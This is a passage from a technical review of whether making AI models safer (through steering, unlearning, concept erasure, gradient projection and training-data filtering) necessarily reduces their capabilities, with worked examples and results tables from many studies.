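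Simple algorithms come close to these values as long as *n* is at most about √*d*. Together with the lower bound, they show approximately where the floor is, as well as that it exists. The floor depends on the task as well as the data. For a two-way version of the grouping task from 2021, the requirement falls as *d*/2²ⁿ, so each additional example divides it by four.

Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face many problems of this kind. A model places similar passages close together in its internal space, and many subjects appear only a few times in its training text, so it has to recognise a small cluster from a few members. This is a good reason to expect some memorisation in language models, but it doesn't prove they need it, because nobody has shown that their clusters have the shapes and independence that the proofs assume. The bounds also apply only to limiting stored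 detail, so they don't establish any loss of capability from making a model refuse requests or changing its opinions.

### A floor on error from limited feedback

Developers also have limited information about what people want. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats human feedback as a narrow channel. A person has some aim in mind, forms a judgement, and expresses it in a signal such as a rating. If the channel carries at most *C* bits and there are *M* equally likely aims, each of which calls for a different answer, then in the simplest case

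error rate ≥ 1 − (*C* + 1)/log₂ *M*.

With 1,024 possible aims, log₂ *M* is 10. The error rate is then at least 50% if the channel carries 4 bits, and at least 10% if it carries 8. The bound follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information, and it holds for every learner.

The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so Cao concludes that more labels alone can't push the error below the bound. This follows from the setup, in which every example has a new aim and the system gets one signal about each aim. Ratings from other people about other aims don't help the system work out what this person wants now. If all the signals were about the same aim, their information would add up. Three signals of 4 bits could carry 12 bits, more than the 10 needed, and the bound would fall to zero. A developer who trains a model on one fixed policy, with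 thousands of labels that all express it, is much closer to this second case.

Even where the bound applies, it limits only how closely a system can match what people want. The formula has no term for mathematics, reading or any other ability that the model had before, so it doesn't establish a capability cost. A low channel capacity could put a behaviour target out of reach for every method, but that wouldn't show that reaching a target requires losing capability. The same limit applies to the original model, which doesn't know the person's aim either, so comparing the two models needn't show any loss. Cao suggests that the result helps to interpret the alignment tax as an information constraint, but proving this would require showing that errors about people's aims must damage other abilities. The InstructGPT experiments give a reason to doubt that, since mixing in pretraining text recovered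 most of the lost scores without any better feedback.

### A bound for steering

Proofs are easier when they cover only one way of changing a model. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) studies steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers often find the vector by comparing the model's activity on pairs of good and bad texts. The vector's length *r* sets the strength of the change.

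Wolf and colleagues score behaviour as the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one, so the score *B* runs from −1 to 1. They assume that the vector separates good answers from bad ones, so that a longer vector adds proportionally more to the log-odds of a good answer. If *B*₀ is the score without steering, then

*B*(*r*) ≥ tanh(*kr* + arctanh *B*₀),

where *k* describes how well the vector works on this model. For small *r* the guaranteed gain is about *k*(1 − *B*₀²)*r*, which is linear in the length of the vector.

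Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Here Wolf and colleagues assume that the vector shifts the leading answers at random, because it has nothing to do with the subject. A small example shows why random shifts do harm on balance. Suppose two wrong answers are equally likely, and steering raises the log-probability of one by *x* and lowers the other by *x*, relative to the right answer. Their combined weight is multiplied by (*eˣ* + *e*⁻*ˣ*)/2, which is at least 1 + *x*²/2. The linear effects cancel, and a quadratic one remains. With *P*₀ as the probability of a correct answer before steering, the bound is

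*P*(*r*) ≤ *P*₀ / (*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀) × *a* × (1 + *s*²*r*²/2)).

The number *s* is the strength of the random shifts, and *a* is a factor of at most 1. The bound gets looser as *a* gets smaller.

Wolf and colleagues fitted values of *k* between 0.5 and 3 for Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and its chat version. They estimated *s* at between 0.1 and 0.66. The table uses *k* = 1 and *s* = 0.4 for a model that starts with a behaviour score of −0.5 and answers 60% of questions correctly. It also uses *a* = 1 and takes both bounds as exact to show the shape of the trade-off.

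| Vector length | Behaviour score | Gain | Correct answers (%) | Loss (points) | Loss per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.42 | 0.08 | 59.98 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 59.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 58.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 53.2 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 39.7 | 20.3 | 13.6 |

For short vectors, the capability loss is proportional to *r*² and the behavioural gain to *r*, so the loss per unit of gain is proportional to *r*. A small improvement in behaviour reduces capability very little, while a nearly complete one reduces it a lot. Even in this idealised form, the result doesn't support the view that capability falls at a fixed rate as alignment improves.

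The actual theorem proves less than the table suggests. Wolf and colleagues found that the part of *a* that depends on the question was at most 0.5, and the leading answers in their model covered about 90% of the probability, so *a* is at most about 0.45. With no steering, the bound then allows up to 77% accuracy for a model that answers 60% of questions correctly. The bound falls below the model's unsteered accuracy, whatever that is, only when the vector is longer than about 3.9, or 2.4 if *s* is 0.66. In the experiments, a length of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive, so the theorem doesn't rule out steering without losing accuracy over much of the useful range. With ten leading answers, the theorem also has only an 80% probability of holding for a given question.

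Wolf and colleagues did measure a loss when they tested the steered models on programming tasks and on multiple-choice questions about law, genetics and computer science. Performance peaked near zero steering and fell off roughly as a parabola. But the measured loss is again only an upper bound for steering in general, since the theorem assumes that side effects are random. An engineer who knew which internal directions mattered for other subjects could look for a vector that avoids them. Wolf and colleagues point out that fine-tuning has an advantage over steering because it needn't produce these random side effects. Young's geometric theory is similarly restricted because it caps the size of the change.

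### Erasure with and without a test

The clearest floor for a class of methods concerns unlearning. *SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that recognise objects, faces or speakers and must forget some of their classes. Such a classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, the feature vector *z*, and scores each class by a weighted sum of those numbers. Several published methods make the classifier forget by applying the same linear map *T* to every feature vector, to remove the directions in which the forgotten classes differ from one another.

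Cai and colleagues count the classes as deleted if no linear test on the new features can tell them apart better than chance. They measure the capability cost as the average squared change in the scores of the classes to be kept. Let *U* be the space of directions that separate the average feature vectors of the forgotten classes, and let *W* be the matrix of weights for the retained ones. Under the assumptions of the theorem, the lowest cost for any linear map that deletes the classes is

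‖*W P*‖²,

where *P* projects onto *U* and the double bars stand for the root of the sum of squared entries.

In a short proof, Cai and colleagues assume that the features of retained inputs vary equally in all directions (they also prove a version without this assumption). The cost of a map *T* is then ‖*W*(*I* − *T*)‖², where *I* is the map that changes nothing. Multiplying by *P*, the projection onto *U*, cannot increase this, so the cost is at least ‖*W*(*I* − *T*)*P*‖². If the features in each class have the same bell-shaped spread, deletion requires *T* to send every direction in *U* to zero. Then *TP* = 0, so the cost is at least ‖*WP*‖². The map that removes only *U* has exactly this cost.

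With two forgotten classes, *U* is a single direction. Suppose the retained classes depend on one other direction, with squared weights summing to 4. If the two directions are at right angles, the floor is zero. At 60 degrees it is 4 × cos² 60° = 1, and if they coincide it is 4. Entanglement can therefore be defined exactly as the angle between the forgotten and retained directions, weighted by how heavily the retained classes rely on the retained direction. Researchers have derived a related overlap bound for image generators.

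In the networks that Cai and colleagues tested, the directions that separated the forgotten classes lay almost entirely within the space that the retained classes used. The formula predicted the measured changes in scores with an *R*² between 0.93 and 1.00. A changed score doesn't always change the classifier's answer, so the floor isn't a direct measure of lost accuracy, although the two coincided where entanglement was strongest.

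Cai and colleagues then got below this floor with a different kind of map. Their method replaces *z* with *z* − *g*(*z*)*Qz*, where *Q* projects onto the directions to be erased and *g*(*z*) is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate opens when the original classifier gives its highest score to a forgotten class, and stays nearly closed otherwise. Because the amount of erasure depends on the input, the map isn't linear and the theorem doesn't apply.

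This working system implements the existence argument, using the gate as the test. As the argument predicts, the capability loss depends on the gate's mistakes, and a perfect gate would delete the forgotten classes without any loss. If a hard gate opens wrongly on a share α of retained inputs, the loss is at most √α times a constant that doesn't depend on the gate. If it misses a share *m* of the inputs from *K* forgotten classes, no classifier working on the new features can identify those classes with an average accuracy above 1/*K* + *m*. For ten classes and a miss rate of 3%, that limit is 13%.

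On a speaker-recognition task with ten forgotten speakers, Cai and colleagues erased the same directions with and without the gate. They then trained a fresh classifier on each set of features to see what information was left. The classifier recognised 80.9% of the retained speakers' recordings without the gate and 92.4% with it, and none of the forgotten speakers' recordings in either case. With 5, 10 or 20 forgotten classes, the change in retained scores was between 2.3 and about 299 times smaller than the floor for linear maps.

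The theorem is correct that the capability cost is unavoidable with a single linear map, but a developer who can add a gate avoids most of it. Unlike deletion, this method leaves the original network unchanged, so a person with access to the weights could remove the gate and recover the forgotten classes. Cai and colleagues tested the features that the deployed system produces, which is the right check for a service that keeps its weights private. They did not test language models, where deciding whether an input is about the forgotten subject can be much harder than identifying which of a hundred speakers is talking.

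### Ceilings on the damage

Some theorems about alignment and capability limit how large a loss can be, and readers can easily mistake them for floors. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026) proves one for best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes *N* answers to a prompt, a scoring program rates them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. A developer can use this method to make a model safer without changing its weights.

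Kulynych and Asoodeh show that if a measure between 0 and 1 averages *p* for the original model, it averages at most 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ* under best-of-*N*. Applied to the error rate, this bound guarantees that a model with accuracy *q* keeps an accuracy of at least *qᴺ*, because the chosen answer must be correct if all *N* answers are. For a model that is right 95% of the time, with *N* = 4, accuracy can't fall below 81.5%. An older method, based on a general measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved, guarantees only about 39%.

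The new guarantee is the strongest that covers every scoring program, because a program that always scored wrong answers above right ones would lower accuracy to exactly 81.5%, while one that did the reverse would raise it to 99.999%. The theorem therefore allows anything from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of almost 5. If best-of-4 meets the behaviour target, the floor is at most 13.5 points. A measured cost would also give an upper bound on the floor. Proving a floor for best-of-*N* would require showing that every scoring program strict enough to meet the target lowers accuracy by at least some stated amount.

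## If many methods reach the same limit, is that limit a floor?

Proofs cover only the methods that fit their assumptions, so researchers often argue from repeated failure instead. If many techniques all stop at about the same capability cost, that suggests the cost comes from the problem itself. But the techniques may all fail for the same reason, such as starting from the same trained model, following the same kind of training objective, or running at settings that nobody tuned for the task.

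### What thirteen failures are worth

Suppose thirteen methods fail to beat some limit. If the limit is a floor, all thirteen were bound to fail. If it isn't, each had some chance of beating it, say 50%. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that all thirteen fail is then 0.5¹³, or about 0.0001. Thirteen failures would therefore be about 8,000 times more likely if the limit is a floor than if it isn't, which would convince almost anyone that it is.

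Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the shared starting model alone stops all thirteen methods, even though other models have no such floor. The probability of joint failure without a general floor becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.0001, or about 0.4, so the evidence favours a floor by only 2.5 to 1. That should raise a 20% belief in the floor to 38%, whereas failures of independent methods should have raised it above 99.9%. Testing more methods on the same model hardly helps, since even a thousand failures couldn't push the ratio above 2.5 to 1.

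Whether a shared cause weakens the evidence for a floor can depend on the scope of the claim. If the claim is about one trained model, an obstacle in that model's structure is the floor itself, so it doesn't weaken the evidence. Untuned settings, a shared training objective or a flawed test weaken the evidence at any scope.

### Thirteen ways to erase a horse

The most thorough current case for such a floor concerns image generators. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written prompt. A developer may want it to stop drawing one thing, such as a horse, but still draw donkeys. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen published methods for doing this on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator. Two of the methods edit the model's weights with a formula, seven fine-tune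 the model, and four intervene while it generates a picture.

The targets were dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. For each one, Wang and colleagues wrote direct prompts that named the target and indirect prompts that only hinted at it, such as a jockey at a racetrack for horse. They also wrote prompts for neighbouring concepts, such as donkey, and for unrelated ones, such as cactus. A classifier gave each picture one of 65 labels. In the table, erasure is the share of pictures from direct prompts that did not get the target's label. Leakage is the share of pictures from indirect prompts that did get the target's label. Neighbour preservation is the classifier's accuracy on neighbouring concepts as a percentage of its accuracy before the edit.

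| Method | Type | Erasure (%) | Leakage (%) | Neighbour preservation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
| UCE | formula | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | during generation | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | fine-tuning | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | during generation | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | formula | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | fine-tuning | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

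None of the thirteen methods averaged both more than 90% erasure and more than 80% neighbour preservation. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest, with 94.2% erasure and 76.4% preservation.

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlap inside the model. At a chosen layer and generation step, each prompt produces a list of numbers, called its activation. Activations from prompts that yield horses occupy one region of the space of possible activations, and those from prompts that yield donkeys occupy another. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the target concept's slightly enlarged region that the enlarged regions of other concepts also cover. To estimate κ, they counted the target activations that were at least as close to an activation from a neighbouring concept as target activations typically are to each other. The estimate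 was 0.27 for castle and 0.89 for dog.

Damage rose with overlap. STEREO preserved 32.0% of castle's neighbours, 27.6% of cat's, 14.7% of horse's, 13.8% of bear's and 1.8% of dog's, which is exactly the order of their κ values. SEOT, a gentler method, removed 98% of the castles that prompts asked for by name and preserved 98.2% of the neighbours. On dog it managed only 68% erasure with 84.2% preservation, and leakage was 30%, slightly above the 27% of the unedited model. (Even the castle result is less impressive than it looks. Indirect prompts produced castles only 9.5% of the time before the edit, and SEOT lowered this to 6.5%.)

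Five more targets, tested with four of the methods, showed the same trend, but more weakly. Average neighbour preservation fell only about six points, from 65.0% for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for car (κ = 0.83), even though the overlap more than doubled.

### The bound and its derivation

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why no method escaped. Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model draws the target. Let γ be a cap on how far the edit moves activations, on average, for prompts about other concepts. Let *L* be the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change for each unit that an activation moves. Then

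γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/*L*.

The derivation starts with a prompt that always produced a horse before the edit and does so with probability at most ε afterwards. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/*L*. If a share κ of the prompts for other concepts lies in the same region and moves at least as far, the average movement over all prompts for other concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/*L*.

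Wang and colleagues estimated *L* at about 0.174. With ε at 5%, the minimum movement for a horse prompt is 5.5 units. The bound on the average movement for other concepts is then 4.9 units when the target is dog and 1.5 units when it is castle. Perfect erasure with no movement is impossible whenever κ is above zero.

Wang and colleagues present the theorem as a floor that applies to every method, provided the edited model moves the target's activations as they assume. The theorem does have that form, but whether it is a floor on capability loss depends on what its terms measure.

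### Movement is not the same as damage

The activation for a donkey prompt can move a long way while the model still produces a donkey. The constant *L* sets only a maximum on how much the output can change for a given movement, so a lower bound on movement doesn't imply a lower bound on lost ability.

Measurements that Wang and colleagues report in an appendix show that how far activations move is only loosely connected to how much ability survives, so it can't be what determines it. When they erased castle, the fine-tuning method ESD moved the activations of neighbouring concepts by 128.4 units on average and STEREO moved them by 75.9, yet ESD preserved 83% of the neighbours and STEREO only 32%. (They took these figures at another layer and without averaging over the picture, so the scale differs from the one above.) When they erased dog, the two methods moved the neighbours almost equally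 far, 235.4 and 257.0 units, but ESD preserved 93.5% and STEREO 1.8%. ESD also erased less, with 25% of direct prompts still producing dogs, so it didn't escape the trade-off.

The derivation also has a gap at its central step, which is to show that an edit that moves horse prompts must move nearby donkey prompts too. Wang and colleagues assume that every prompt whose activation falls in the horse region moves by some minimum distance, then appeal to continuity to extend this to the enlarged region. But continuity only rules out sudden jumps, so the movement could still fade from its full size at a horse prompt to nothing at a donkey prompt a short distance away. Wang and colleagues therefore largely assume the collateral disturbance that the theorem is supposed to derive.

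Those assumptions leave out methods that change the output without changing the activations, as the existence argument shows. If the original model draws every picture and a classifier withholds any that contains a horse, the activations don't change. Then γ can be arbitrarily close to zero, and ε is only the classifier's miss rate. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the definition of *L* rules out such methods. The gate in *SCOPE* got below a floor for linear maps in much the same way. Anyone with the weights can remove the filter, as they can the gate, but the theorem doesn't require erasure to withstand that.

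The proof also requires at least a share κ of all non-target prompts to fall in the overlap, but κ is a share of the horse region, not of the other concepts' prompts. Of the 64 other concepts in the classifier's vocabulary, Wang and colleagues identify seven as neighbours of horse and treat the overlap with the rest as negligible. If prompts are spread evenly over the 64, at most about 11% can fall in the overlap, while the estimated κ for horse is 0.81. Averaging over only the neighbours would remove much of this problem, and the experiments already measure neighbours separately.

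### The checks in the appendices

Wang and colleagues tested their assumptions more carefully than is usual for such a theorem. They varied prompts in four ways, from swapping in a synonym to naming an unrelated object, and measured the ratio of the change in a concept's probability to the distance its activation moved. Over hundreds of pairs, this ratio never exceeded 0.174, which supports the idea that the original model responds smoothly. But the proof compares the original model with the edited one, and they did not estimate *L* across that change. They describe *L* as an effective constant for the whole network because other layers also affect the result.

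Six methods that erase the concept "horse" all moved the model's activations on horse prompts, by roughly 6 to 16 units, and all moved activations for related animals at least as much as for unrelated objects. TRUST moved horse prompts by 15.8 units, related animals by 8.8 and unrelated objects by 3.1. This is good evidence that edits spread to concepts the model represents in a similar way. The TRUST result also shows that a method can move related concepts much less than the target, so there is room to reduce the spread.

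Their boldest quantitative claim is that STEREO operates close to the bound, because the movement it causes in neighbouring concepts is almost proportional to κ across the five targets. The figures for cat contradict this. AdvUnlearn erased cat more completely than STEREO and moved its neighbours less than half as far. It achieved 100% erasure with no leakage, against STEREO's 93% erasure and 7% leakage. It moved the neighbours by 110.5 units, against 234.2 for STEREO, and preserved 72% of them, against 28%.

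### How far the limit belongs to one model

Every main experiment used the same starting model, and κ changes when the model changes. For castle it was 0.27 on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 on SDXL, a later generator. It also varied within v1.4, reaching 0.77 for castle at an earlier generation step. Castle was even found to be more entangled than cat at one of the six layers tested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the ranking of concepts, which stayed fairly stable across layers and steps. A developer can use the ranking to predict which concepts will be hard to erase, but not to determine the size of a floor.

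The results on SDXL matter most for the argument from thirteen failures. On the first model, the target-by-target results show erasure above 90% together with preservation above 80% only for castle and snake, the two least entangled targets. On SDXL, ESD alone reached 99% erasure and 90.9% preservation for cat, with a κ of 0.65, and 91% and 85.0% for castle, with a κ of 0.72. On the first model, ESD had removed only 66% of cats. Wang and colleagues used a different version of ESD with a higher learning rate on SDXL, and they report no leakage rates there, so part of the improvement may come from the settings or from a weaker test. Still, one familiar method on a different model passed both thresholds at levels of overlap similar to those where every method had failed on the first model. On a third generator, FLUX, ESD preserved only 36% to 41% of neighbours.

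The choice of neighbours also makes some loss unavoidable by definition, because some neighbours are examples of the target. Dog's neighbours were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever. No method can produce a model that never draws a dog but can still draw a labrador. This is easy to miss because the classifier counts a picture labelled "labrador" as free of dogs. Horse's neighbours include mare, stallion and foal, as well as donkey and zebra. Part of the loss recorded for these targets is like the chemistry marks lost by a model that must refuse chemistry questions. A test of entanglement should use only neighbours that aren't examples of the target, such as donkey rather than foal.

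Finally, Wang and colleagues did not test all thirteen methods thoroughly. They mostly used each method's published settings and report one setting per method. UCE, which had the best neighbour preservation, can take a list of concepts to protect, but they left the list empty. For SLD, they used only the most aggressive preset. If each method at default settings has a 10% chance of beating a limit that isn't real, the probability of thirteen independent failures is 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. The failures then favour a real floor by only about 4 to 1, before allowing for the shared model.

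### A limit that kept moving

Safety training of language models is a useful comparison because the apparent limit there has moved several times. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024), Lin and colleagues studied an early remedy, model averaging, which combines the weights from before and after training. The later blends of Hu and colleagues also do this.

Sun and colleagues compared averaging with their own method, gradient projection, which removes the part of each safety step that overlaps with general abilities. In the fine-tuning experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaging recovered 4.4 of the 7 points lost on IFEval but erased more than half of the safety gain on StrongREJECT. Projection recovered more of the lost points and erased far less of the safety gain.

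Projection relies on a first-order approximation. If *g* is the gradient of the loss on some general ability and Δ is a small change in the weights, the loss changes by about *g* · Δ. Projection makes Δ perpendicular to *g*, so this product is zero. Sun and colleagues used two such gradients in their main setting, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and up to 200 examples were enough for each.

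The clearest improvement came with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. On the same Qwen model, adding projection to DPO raised the scores on all four safety tests, so weaker safety can't explain the retained ability. DPO alone had lowered the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.33 to 1.57, and adding projection brought it back to 3.35. Small losses remained compared with the original model: 0.7 points on the knowledge test MMLU, 0.9 on IFEval and 3.5 on AdvGLUE, which tests robustness to misleading wording.

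The remaining loss was larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning followed by DPO. Its IFEval score fell from 67.28 to 43.25 without projection, and still fell almost 10 points, to 57.67, with it. Its StrongREJECT score was 5 points lower with projection than without. The method has known weaknesses that could account for some of this. The approximation holds only for small steps, it protects only the abilities that the reference examples represent, and the gradients go out of date. When Sun and colleagues computed the gradients once and never refreshed them, the SimpleQA score stayed at 1.50 in the Qwen experiment. Refreshing them lengthens training, which took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49 minutes in their fine-tuning experiment.

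### Choosing which parts to train

A different remedy leaves the training steps alone and restricts where they apply. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, worked with attention heads, the small units in each layer of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on. Their method, CAST, gives each head *h* a conflict score before safety training begins:

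*C*(*h*) = ((1 − cos φ)/2) × exp(*u* − *s*).

Here φ is the angle between the change to the head that would help safety and the change that would help general ability. *u* and *s* are the head's ranks, from 0 to 1, for how much switching it off changes general ability and refusals, respectively. For a head with an angle of 120 degrees, the first factor is 0.75. Its score is 1.51 if *u* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.2, and 0.37 if those ranks are swapped. CAST trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores and freezes the rest.

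Cai and colleagues also combined CAST with PCGrad, an older technique that removes the part of a safety step that directly opposes general ability. Four of their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have almost the same safety score, so they are easy to compare. The original model averaged 67.2% on the three safety tests and 66.1% on four tests of knowledge and mathematics.

| Training | Safety average (%) | Capability average (%) | Cost (points) |
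|---|---|---|---|
| All heads, ordinary fine-tuning | 90.6 | 36.8 | 29.3 |
| All heads, PCGrad | 89.8 | 59.7 | 6.4 |
| Random quarter of heads, PCGrad | 89.8 | 60.2 | 5.9 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter, PCGrad | 89.7 | 64.8 | 1.3 |

At roughly 90% safety, the smallest known capability loss for this model fell from 29 points to just over 1 without any change to the starting model. The 29-point figure was never a good estimate of a floor. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had dropped from 87.4% to 20.8%, and in the examples Cai and colleagues print, it gives bare answers instead of working through the steps. Some of the 29 points may therefore reflect a lost habit of writing out steps rather than a lost ability.

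With ordinary fine-tuning, most of the recovery in Llama's capability average came from training fewer heads rather than from choosing which heads to train. Training a random quarter of the heads raised that average from 36.8% to 57.8%, compared with 61.3% for the lowest-conflict quarter.

The results for the other two models are less decisive. With ordinary fine-tuning, CAST kept far more of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ability than training all heads did, but its safety average was lower, at 81.5% against 88.7%. On Mistral-7B, CAST's safety average was also lower, at 65.1% against 73.0%. These comparisons therefore don't separate the effect of a better method from the effect of a weaker change in behaviour. With PCGrad on Qwen, CAST matched the capability of full training and was 3 points safer, a real but modest gain.

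Cai and colleagues list further limits. They trained only the query projections, one set of weights in each head, and left out the layers that hold most of a model's parameters. They computed the conflict scores once, although conflicts may shift during training. The scores also depend on the sample used to compute them, which came from MMLU, one of the four capability tests.

These language-model results don't refute Wang and colleagues. Refusing dangerous requests and solving equations are less alike than drawing horses and drawing donkeys, so they are easier for a developer to separate. But the results do show that a persistent cost is weak evidence of a floor when every attempt uses the same few ideas. Before anyone tried selecting heads, PCGrad on all heads and PCGrad on a random quarter of them had costs within half a point of each other, and both costs were at least 4.6 points higher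 than another method could achieve.

### What would make agreement informative

Agreement across different starting models is stronger evidence of a floor than agreement across methods. If each of three independently built models has a 40% chance of blocking every method for reasons specific to that model, the probability that all three block every method is 0.4³, or 0.064. Failure of every method on all three models therefore favours a general floor by about 16 to 1, compared with 2.5 to 1 for one model. Models built on the same data with the same architecture would add less evidence, because their obstacles would probably be the same.

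The methods should also act at different stages of a model's development. All thirteen erasure methods work on a finished model, in which the overlap between horse and donkey already exists. A developer who changes the pretraining data or the training procedure may be able to limit that overlap as it forms. If methods at both stages reached the same limit, the structure of one finished model could no longer explain the result.

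Each method also needs the same number of trial settings and the same data about what to keep. Otherwise, a method's failure may only show that its default settings suit another task.

The most informative failure would come from a rival method designed to beat the limit. If such a method had an 80% chance of success without a floor, its failure alone would favour a floor by 5 to 1, as long as it didn't share an obstacle with the earlier attempts. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind for image classifiers that must forget one subclass and still recognise closely related ones. The first stage raises the model's loss on the forget set while holding its loss on unrelated images steady. The second stage repairs the damage to the model's performance on the related subclasses.

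Cheng and colleagues first tried ordinary gradient projection for the repair. It kept the average loss on the forget set constant, but the model began to recognise the forgotten images again. For example, if the losses on two forgotten images change from 3 and 3 to 0.1 and 5.9, the average stays the same even though the model has relearned the first image. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a penalty on changes in the whole distribution of losses, measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance. Here, that distance is the root of the average squared difference between the two sets of losses after each is sorted. In the example, it is 2.9.

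They report that the resulting method makes the model forget reliably and retains more accuracy than existing methods, including on the close relatives. Any method that controls forgetting only through its average loss can fail in the way they found. A dozen such methods could therefore have reached the same limit, and their agreement would have been evidence about the use of average loss rather than evidence of a floor.

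## Does the cost survive when a model is trained from scratch?

Training a new model is a stronger test of an irreducible cost than editing a finished one, in which the behaviour is already entangled with other capabilities. Two training runs on the same data can produce models that score alike but store their knowledge differently, so a cost found by editing one of them may be specific to that model. If the cost recurs in newly trained models, a quirk of one model can't explain it. The remaining possible causes are the data, architecture, compute and training method, and the question widens from what one trained model can do to what a training budget can produce. If a new model met the target without losing capability, the minimum cost for that budget would be zero or less, however badly edited models did.

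These experiments are expensive, which helps explain why most of them use small models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the largest one here, and each full training run of its 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 15,600 GPU-hours. The pretraining contract cost $476,000.

### Filtering documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted an open model that lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons and can't easily regain it. They tested behaviour with WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to such weapons but harmless in itself. Three other models could answer 405 of the questions from the options alone, so the team dropped those and kept the other 868. They also used a cloze version, in which the options are never shown together and the model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability.

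To build the filters, the researchers had a larger model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the forbidden subjects. The strong filter discards any document that contains two or more of these terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set of 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 9.36% of those in a final stage of 50 billion tokens, which had more science and instructions. The weak filter works the same way on the main set, but in the final stage a small classifier checks each flagged document and keeps the harmless ones, so only 4.96% are removed. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so the filtered models trained on a little of their text twice.

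| Training data | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice (%) | WMDP-Bio, cloze (%) | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 76.44 | 47.08 | 55.75 | 56.05 |
| Strong filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 75.73 | 47.29 | 55.90 | 55.53 |
| Weak filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 76.88 | 54.05 | 55.78 | 57.88 |

On the cloze questions, both filtered models scored about 25%, which is what random guessing would give. On the four general tests, the model trained with the strong filter scored half a point lower than the unfiltered model, and the one trained with the weak filter scored 1.8 points higher.

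The apparent gain comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and is probably noise. When O'Brien and colleagues separately checked an unfiltered model at the same stage, it scored 51.87 on LAMBADA, almost five points above the figure in the table. Without LAMBADA, the unfiltered model averages 59.0 and the four filtered models (these two and two further combinations) average between 58.3 and 59.2. So filtering lowered the average on these tests by less than a point, and possibly not at all. Part of the strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU may also come from removing the targeted material, since MMLU includes questions on virology.

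O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered model merely lacked practice with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 documents in that format. Both gained about 2 points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap of nearly 10 points between them stayed the same.

The retain tests are less convincing than the forgetting tests because these models are weak for their size, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The unfiltered model gets 45% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Damage to advanced abilities would not have appeared, because the models can't yet do hard reasoning.

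This result matters because the filtered models met a demanding target. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subjects, over ten times as much as post-hoc methods known as circuit breaking did. Those methods, which scramble a model's internal activity on forbidden subjects, also did little harm to the general scores. The existence argument, which puts a test in front of an unchanged model, doesn't cover targets of this kind because it leaves the knowledge in the weights. Filtering shows that a model can resist this much tampering with almost no measured loss elsewhere.

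### Filtering words

Filtering out whole documents can discard useful text. An article on growing vegetables without soil may mention food poisoning in one sentence, and a document filter must either keep that sentence or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They aimed to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, the closest subject, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

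They tried two versions. In loss masking, the model reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a blank marker also replaces the words, so the model never sees them. A small classifier decides which words count as medical using the text on both sides, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by varying how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and training a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. When the two methods gave the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology text. The extra loss on biology text under document filtering therefore came from the method. A laboratory that had only filtered documents could have wrongly attributed it to the subjects themselves.

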